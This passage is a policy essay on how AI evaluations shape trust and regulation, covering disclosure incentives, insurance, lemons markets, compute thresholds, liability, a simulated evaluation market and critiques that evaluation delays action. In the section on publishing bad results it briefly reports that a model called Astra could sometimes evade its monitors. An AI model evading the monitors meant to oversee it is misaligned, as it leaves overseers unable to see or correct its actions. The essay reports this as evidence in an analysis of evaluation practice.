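The public can benefit from an evaluation without understanding it, as long as someone who does understand it acts visibly. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and experts must interpret the rest. They list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need reliable conclusions from auditors.

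Journalists reach the most people. They can ask an evaluator what it was not allowed to see, or compare a system card with the developer's earlier promises. But a news story has room for one or two findings, and an alarming one attracts more readers than a careful statement of scope. A journalist who reports that the hospital model "can hack hospitals" describes the 13 successes fairly accurately but omits that the simulated networks had no security staff.

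Business customers have more reason to read the details because they bear some of the consequences of a mistake. A hospital group buying an AI system can ask for the full evaluation report under a confidentiality agreement, test the product in its own offices and write the promised safeguards into the contract. Smaller hospitals that can't afford any of this can then learn something from its decision to buy. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that organisations make independent evaluation part of their purchasing process, but point out that organisations rarely have the information they need from the developer to evaluate a tool in the setting where they use it. A large customer may also have bought the system because it was cheap, so its purchase is only weak evidence of safety.

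An insurer sets its premium partly by estimating how likely a claim is. If it thinks the hospital developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a covered claim of $50 million, its expected cost is $1 million a year. If a good audit convinces the insurer that the chance is only 1%, it can afford to cut the premium by up to $500,000, which is about what a limited audit costs. The developer then has a financial reason to commission a strict audit, because a lenient one would not persuade an insurer that loses money if it underestimates the risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

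However, insurers care only about losses they have agreed to cover. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $5 billion. An affordable premium is therefore better evidence about common failures than about catastrophes.

Investors also study the evidence closely, but their interests differ more from the public's. They want to know whether a developer will face lawsuits, lose customers or have to withdraw a model. They also profit from capable models, including models whose abilities are dangerous. A company's value may therefore rise after an evaluation because investors think the model is safer, or because they think it is more powerful than they had expected.

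If a newspaper, a hospital group and an insurer all base their endorsements on the same audit, the endorsements can look like independent confirmation but provide little more evidence than the audit itself. They deserve more weight if each organization had its own access to the system or ran its own tests.

### Publishing bad results

A bad evaluation result should lower confidence in the model because it reveals a fault. But publishing the result may raise confidence in the developer, because it shows that the developer looked for faults and was willing to admit one. When OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, for example, a reader could reasonably have trusted Astra less and OpenAI's reporting more.

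Careful developers find more faults in their models, so publishing results can make them look worse than less careful ones. Suppose two companies' models each have 40 serious faults. One company tests thoroughly, finds 20 and publishes them all. The other finds and publishes four. Readers who count published faults will think the first company's model is five times as bad, although the two models are equally faulty and the first company is in a much better position to fix its model. To avoid this, reports need to state how much testing the company did, and readers or journalists have to take that into account.

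A company that stays silent about its test results should lose public trust, but it often loses too little. In the earlier example with the strict tester, suppose that only half of the developers of each kind take the test, and that those that fail say nothing. An observer can't distinguish the failures from the developers that never took part. Silence then lowers confidence that a company is careful from 50% to about 38%, whereas admitting a failure would lower it to 7%, so a developer that fails keeps much more trust by saying nothing. The US government's testing scheme has this problem because companies need not disclose even that they took part, as CBS News reported.

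When a developer doesn't publish an evaluation result, people may not draw even the limited conclusion that its silence justifies. In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player private information to reveal or withhold. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* reports that these players tended to reveal favourable information and withhold the rest, and that many of the other players were not sceptical enough about the missing information. Repeated feedback made them more sceptical. The public gets little such feedback about AI developers, because a hidden test result may never come out.

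A company looks better when it discloses a problem itself than when someone else reveals it. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing Thunder*, tested this with news of a crisis at an organisation. Participants rated the organisation as more credible when it broke the news itself. But people who found it more credible also tended to consider the crisis less severe. A frank admission can therefore lead people to underestimate a danger, even though the facts are the same whoever reports them.

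A developer deciding whether to publish must also consider lawsuits and competitors. Avin and colleagues describe competition as a collective action problem, because each company would benefit from a shared record of incidents, but the first to contribute looks worse than those that stay silent. They suggest anonymous reports to a trusted third party until disclosure becomes compulsory. Anonymity would help engineers learn from each other's failures, but it would not build trust in the companies that reported honestly, because nobody would know which ones they were. Requiring all developers to disclose would avoid that problem, but each disclosure would be weaker evidence of good character because the company had no choice.

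### Evaluation as publicity

Critics can object that developers use evaluations as advertising. A company chooses which outside groups to invite and puts the best results in its launch announcement. Even an alarming result can help sales, because a model rated dangerous for cybersecurity must also be very good at finding flaws in software. The public is already suspicious of the industry's motives. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% mainly to protect the public.

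Research on websites shows that a certification that is easy to get can mislead the public. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied seals that websites display to reassure visitors. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe's, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. The seal from BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements, was a mildly positive sign of trustworthiness.

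The best reply to the objection is that a result can be both good publicity and good evidence. A careful company has good reason to advertise passing a strict test. The result is only publicity if a careless company could have obtained and advertised the same one. An observer can therefore ask whether the developer would have had to publish a failure, and what it gave up because of the result. A company gives up almost nothing by praising its "rigorous testing" in a press release. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra may have impressed some customers, but it also led the company to delay parts of the model's release and restrict its most advanced functions.

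A second worry is that a pass makes people overconfident even when the test was strict. People tend to remember that a company passed and forget what the test covered. Suppose a developer needs adequate safeguards in four areas, and each area independently has a 50% chance of having them. The chance that all four are adequate is about 6%. A pass from the strict tester in cyber security raises the chance for that area to 76%, but the chance for all four rises only to about 10%. A reader who takes the pass to mean that the company is 76% likely to be safe is therefore far too confident. The chance for all four would be higher if the same good habits protected every area, but the cyber test alone could not establish that.

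Kalkar and colleagues would prohibit anyone from extending a finding about one version of a model to its developer or brand. This would prevent the hospital developer from advertising itself as a "verified safe company" after one model passed one test. But it also limits how much evaluations can affect public trust, because most people form opinions about companies and brands, and few know which version of a model they use. An audit of the company's procedures supports a broader conclusion about the company than a model test does.

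Defenders of evaluation can also point out that if the tests stopped, people would not become properly cautious but would judge developers by advertising, personal experience with the products or a chief executive's reputation, which are worse guides to rare and serious harms. Excessive trust is also not the obvious problem in a country where only 3% of adults have a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. The danger of overconfidence is greater among people who make decisions about particular systems, such as a hospital manager who sees a certificate and cancels the hospital's own security tests. An evaluator can reduce that danger by stating on the first page which tests the buyer still needs to run.

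## What happens when reliable evaluation is missing

Reliable evaluation can be missing because nobody has tested a model, because the only test was weak and everyone knows it, or because people have mistaken a weak test for a strong one. People who know that a model is untested or poorly tested can take suitable precautions, but those who overrate a weak test see no need for them. A hospital manager who cancels security tests because of a certificate based on a weak test may therefore end up worse off than one who never saw a certificate.

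### The cost of overrating a test

Suppose a regulator believes that 20% of new models would each cause damage of 100, and that safeguards costing 10 per model would prevent it. Without a test to identify those models, the regulator expects damage of 20 from each new model, so it requires safeguards on all of them.

A regulator now gets a weak test, which all safe models and 80% of dangerous ones pass. If it knows these figures, it will put the risk after a pass at about 17% and keep the safeguards. If it wrongly believes that only 10% of dangerous models pass, it will put the risk at about 2% and drop the safeguards.

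| Situation | Which models get safeguards | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| No test | All | 10 |
| Weak test, known to be weak | All | 10 |
| Weak test, taken for a strong one | Only those that fail | 16.4 |
| Strong test | Only those that fail | 3.8 |

The ranking depends on what the regulator would otherwise have done. If it would have required nothing, the average cost without a test would be 20, and even the overrated test would help because it catches a fifth of the dangerous models. Overrating a test does the most harm where people would otherwise have been careful. It also removes the demand for a better test. A regulator that knows its test is weak could save up to 6.2 per model by getting a strong one, but one that thinks its test is already strong sees nothing to gain.

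People often seem to overrate evaluations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI evaluations, which found that papers frequently made "greater claims than the evidence warrants". According to METR's *Notes*, researchers found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified. A software buyer who took a score of 80% to mean that 80% of repairs were usable would therefore get about half as many usable repairs as expected. Redwood Research has similarly argued that developers' alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards suggest.

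Describing AI evaluations in the language of standards may add to the problem. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs point out that evaluations look like neutral measurements even though AI companies help design and market them.

### Markets with hidden quality

A developer that is careful about safety usually has higher costs. Suppose buyers would value a careful developer's product at 100 and a careless one's at 40, but cannot tell them apart. If half of the developers are careful, buyers will pay up to 70, the average. A careful developer with costs of 80 per sale would lose at least 10 each time, so it leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only careless developers remain, and the price falls to 40. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Each sale the careful developer would have made is a loss of 20, the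 difference between the product's value to the buyer and the cost of supplying it.

Careful developers would stay in the market if they made up at least two-thirds of it, because the average value would then reach 80. An imperfect test can achieve the same result. If careful developers always pass and the test fails half of the careless ones, a product that passes is worth 80 on average.

If buyers mistake a weak test for a strong one, they might pay close to 100 for anything that passes. The careful developer can then stay in the market, but it has a reason to cut corners. If doing so lowered its cost per sale from 80 to 30 and it still passed, its profit per sale would rise from about 20 to about 70.

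#### Assumptions and differences from AI markets

The example assumes that buyers know what share of developers are careful, care only about average value, and learn nothing from experience or reputation. It also assumes a single price and no guarantees. AI markets differ on most of these points:

- Only a few companies make the most advanced models, so buyers can judge each one by its record.
- Customers soon discover whether a model writes good software, though a month's use is unlikely to reveal a rare and serious fault.
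- Developers can offer guarantees. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that some AI providers have promised customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. Such a promise costs a careful developer less, but is worth little if the developer could not pay a very large claim.
- Most of a model's cost comes before the first sale. A careful developer that can't charge more for its care is therefore less likely to shut down than to spend less on safety next time.

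The difference between 100 and 40 also depends on buyers being willing to pay for safety. If the hospital developer's model helps criminals attack other hospitals, its customers may lose nothing, so even perfect information would not make them pay to prevent that harm.

#### An experiment with simulated AI products

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how buyers behave when quality is hidden. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the researchers did not tell participants how many.

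Participants who saw only the systems' names delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct this. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the bad systems had the same high score as the good ones. When six of the ten systems were bad, choosing one with a high score raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to 67%.

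The imperfect label helped people choose better systems when they delegated, though it did not change how often they delegated. Compared with people who saw no label, they made about 1.2 more correct decisions in every ten when there were three bad systems and about 0.8 more when there were six. With nine bad systems, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, but had enough information to be certain which was good. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions, so some misplaced distrust remained even with better evidence.

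The experiment supports publishing imperfect results when buyers know roughly how imperfect the results are. Participants knew how often a bad system would get a high score, something customers of real AI companies usually don't know. The experiment also could not show whether careful developers would leave the market, because the sellers were simulated and the price was fixed.

Other market institutions also depend on evaluation. Moreira Tomei and colleagues examine insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' checks as ways to govern AI, and conclude that all four need accurate information about the systems. Without it, an insurer has to charge every developer a similar premium, so a careful developer gets little financial reward for reducing risk.

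### What regulators can use instead

#### Computing power

A threshold for training compute, which regulators can apply before a model exists, is useful only if compute is a good guide to ability.

Training compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that models trained with more compute generally scored higher on two benchmarks. But newer models did better than older ones trained with the same compute, and Denain had no compute estimates for many of the best models.

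A model can match or outperform another that used more training compute. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered only Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that GPT-5 also used less than the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage after initial training. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute again, so the drop may have been temporary.

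A fixed compute threshold covers a smaller share of dangerous models over time if developers keep finding more efficient methods. Bengio and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have historically brought gains of two to six times a year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls at the same rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years at the slow rate and 5 × 10²³ at the fast one. California's law would no longer cover it in either case, and at the fast rate it would also be far below the EU threshold. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher estimate, though it may be inflated because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on the answers.

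Developers can also add ability in ways that training totals barely register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three:

- giving a finished model more compute when it answers
- training a smaller model on a larger one's output
- fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute

AISI's cyber tests showed how much larger token budgets can add to a model's performance. The gap between compute and ability may be growing as a result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering.

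California's governor raised a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. Critics of evaluation can sometimes use this warning, but it was about which models the bill covered, not about testing them. It also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, because that law's coverage depends on compute too.

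Regulators can best use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine first. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes treating compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run would bring a model under basic rules, and capability tests could move it, or a smaller model, into a stricter tier. Without those tests, a regulator can catch dangerous smaller models only by lowering the threshold, which also brings in more harmless ones.

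#### Rules about process

A regulator can require secure storage of model weights, isolated test environments, complete logs and a named person who approves each release. Inspectors can check all of these without knowing what a model can do. Rules on isolation would have been directly relevant to the incidents of summer 2026.

Many safety procedures take effect only when a test result triggers them. The hospital developer's policy requires a safeguard evaluation if the model can break into networks, but without a capability test nobody knows whether it can. A regulator could require the strictest procedures for every model, at considerable cost to developers of harmless ones. If it required only moderate procedures, the most dangerous models would get too little protection.

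SB 1047 shows how a process rule can depend on evidence that doesn't exist. The original version of the bill would have required developers to determine before release that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Tests are poor at showing that an ability is absent, so an honest developer of an advanced model might never have been able to make that determination.

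#### Liability after harm

If a model causes harm, a court doesn't need an evaluation to show that the model was capable of it. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. SB 1047 would have made more use of liability. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that the bill would have let the state hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

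Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $100 million. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $500 million to eliminate the risk, although society would gain if it did.

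Individual cases are also harder to win without evaluations. If someone used an AI model while making a chemical weapon, the victims' families would need to show that the model had made a difference, and an uplift study might be the best evidence. A developer that had never tested its model could say that it had not foreseen the danger. Unless the law treats a failure to test as carelessness, developers can reduce their liability by not testing. Moreira Tomei and colleagues add that courts have not settled how the law of negligence and related wrongs applies to AI, which makes it harder for insurers to price the risk.

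#### Incident reports

Reports from real use can reveal dangers that testers didn't anticipate. SB 53 lets both developers and the public report critical safety incidents to the state. Even minor incidents can expose a weakness before it causes serious damage.

Incident reports are a poor guide to harms that are rare and enormous. If a model had a 10% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, there would still be a 73% chance of three years without one. A regulator that waited for an incident would get its first warning after the damage was done. Criminals who use a model successfully will not report it, and the number of reports from other users depends on how many there are, how closely they watch the model and whether they can tell that it was involved in an incident.

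#### Restricting every model, or none

A government could forbid the release of all advanced models until someone shows how to make them safe. This is the only substitute for reliable evaluation that could prevent a catastrophe from an ability nobody has detected, and only if the ban also covers internal use. But the public would lose the benefits of every harmless model, and without reliable tests the government would have no good way to decide when to lift the ban.

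Leaving every model unrestricted keeps all the benefits and accepts all the risk. In the earlier example, requiring safeguards on every model leads to smaller losses than requiring none if more than 10% of models are dangerous, and larger losses if fewer are. People who disagree about how many models are dangerous will disagree about the policy, and neither side has reliable test results with which to persuade the other.

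Evaluation allows measures between these extremes. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure important software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the company had not released the model to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. Without evidence of that ability, Anthropic would have had little basis for treating Mythos Preview differently from its other models.

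### A simulated evaluation market

Nobody can run the real AI industry both with and without good evaluations, so *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation. It studies the narrower question of what happens when an evaluator keeps its test questions private.

The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Every developer has a level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark gives those areas different weights. A round proceeds as follows:

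1. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work.
2. The evaluator publishes scores. A developer's published score on a benchmark can rise but never fall.
3. Developers use their scores to update their guesses about what each benchmark rewards.
4. Safety incidents occur at random, less often for developers that invest in safety, and the news outlet covers them.
5. Customers choose products, the regulator may intervene, and funders distribute money for the next round.

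In one version of the simulation, language models make the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders, while in another these decisions follow simple rules. Customers follow fixed rules in both. In a sample run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round, and the regulator ordered an audit five rounds later.

The researchers compared five arrangements, from fully public benchmarks to fully private ones. They measured the gap between a developer's score and how well its product met the needs of the customers for whom the benchmark was most relevant. Moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three (clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions). These results come from ten runs of each arrangement with language models. In 50 runs with simple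 rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

The public version of the clinical benchmark mainly rewarded medical knowledge, but developers had invested more in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it. The private version gave reasoning more weight, so scores rose even though the models knew no more medicine. A hospital that trusted the private version because it was private would have overrated it.

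The simulation is weak evidence about real markets, and Dave and colleagues write that it "predicts no real market". They chose the weights for each benchmark and built the private tests to reward a slightly different mix of abilities. When they kept the questions private without changing the weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the rule-based runs, more than 90% of the effect came directly from the change in scoring, not from developers' responses to it. The two versions agreed on 12 of 13 benchmarks, but they shared a scoring system, so their agreement doesn't show whether that system is realistic.

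The result also depended on the starting benchmarks. With a different set, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. Because every arrangement included an evaluator and developers could neither enter nor leave the market, the study cannot show what happens without evaluation or whether careful developers would go out of business. It does give researchers the hypothesis, which they can check on real leaderboards, that a private test can mislead buyers if it rewards different abilities from the ones it is supposed to measure.

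### Whether evaluations delay action

Some critics think relying on evaluations can make governments slower to act. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, describes how this could happen. An evaluator reports that a model has an alarming ability, the developer releases it anyway, and no disaster follows. After several such releases, officials get used to doing nothing, and opponents of regulation can dismiss the next warning as another false alarm.

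Leicht argues that either interpretation of these results is awkward for evaluators. If the models are already dangerous, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop. If the results only point to future dangers, dramatic reports about current models use up credibility that evaluators will need later.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, claims that evaluation draws money and talent away from campaigns for binding laws. It also objects that evaluators put the burden of proof on outsiders, since developers may continue until someone outside the company shows that a particular model is dangerous. The essay argues that companies should instead have to prove that their research will not cause human extinction.

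The worry about delay has some historical support. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that opponents of tobacco regulation in the 1960s and of action on fossil fuels in the 1980s tried to delay rules by calling for more evidence. An AI company could do the same by asking for another evaluation whenever a regulator proposed a restriction.

Defenders of evaluation can reply that alarming results now have consequences. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release after rating it Critical. Because both companies chose to act, these examples are a better reply to Leicht than to the ControlAI adviser, who was writing about external evaluations that force a company to act.

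Readers of the ControlAI adviser's essay also replied that binding laws now exist, including the EU's AI Act and SB 53, and that evaluators' work had helped to get them passed. Another reply was that legislators find it easier to require a test once somebody has shown how to run it. The second point seems right for rules that depend on test results, but a government can require incident reports or secure storage without waiting for better tests.

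Legislators decide who bears the burden of proof, and evaluations can be used whichever way they decide. American drug law puts the burden on companies, and the trials they must run are evaluations. Congress first required manufacturers to prove that new drugs work in 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster, and it could build on decades of earlier rules.

The absence of a disaster after a warning is also weaker evidence against evaluators than it looks. Suppose each of ten models had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and evaluators warned about all of them. There would still be about a 60% chance that no disaster happened. Officials would be wrong to conclude that the warnings had been mistaken, but Leicht argues that they may do so anyway. He gives no measurements of how officials react to repeated warnings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

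Leicht still supports evaluations and considers safety policy without them a "blunt instrument". He proposes that results lead to clear recommendations, ranging from no release to unrestricted release. Evaluators or a neutral body would also state whether a result concerned the current model or a longer trend, so that others could later check whether a particular warning had been justified. A recommendation would have no legal force, but a company that ignored one would have to do so openly.

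Legislators could prevent delay more directly by deciding what happens when evidence is missing. A law could require strong safeguards for every model above a compute threshold, and let a developer relax them only after an adequate evaluation. The hospital developer would then gain nothing by postponing its test or running a poor one, because the safeguards would stay in place. However, developers who could not afford a good evaluation would have to keep the safeguards even if their models were harmless, and the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a weak test.
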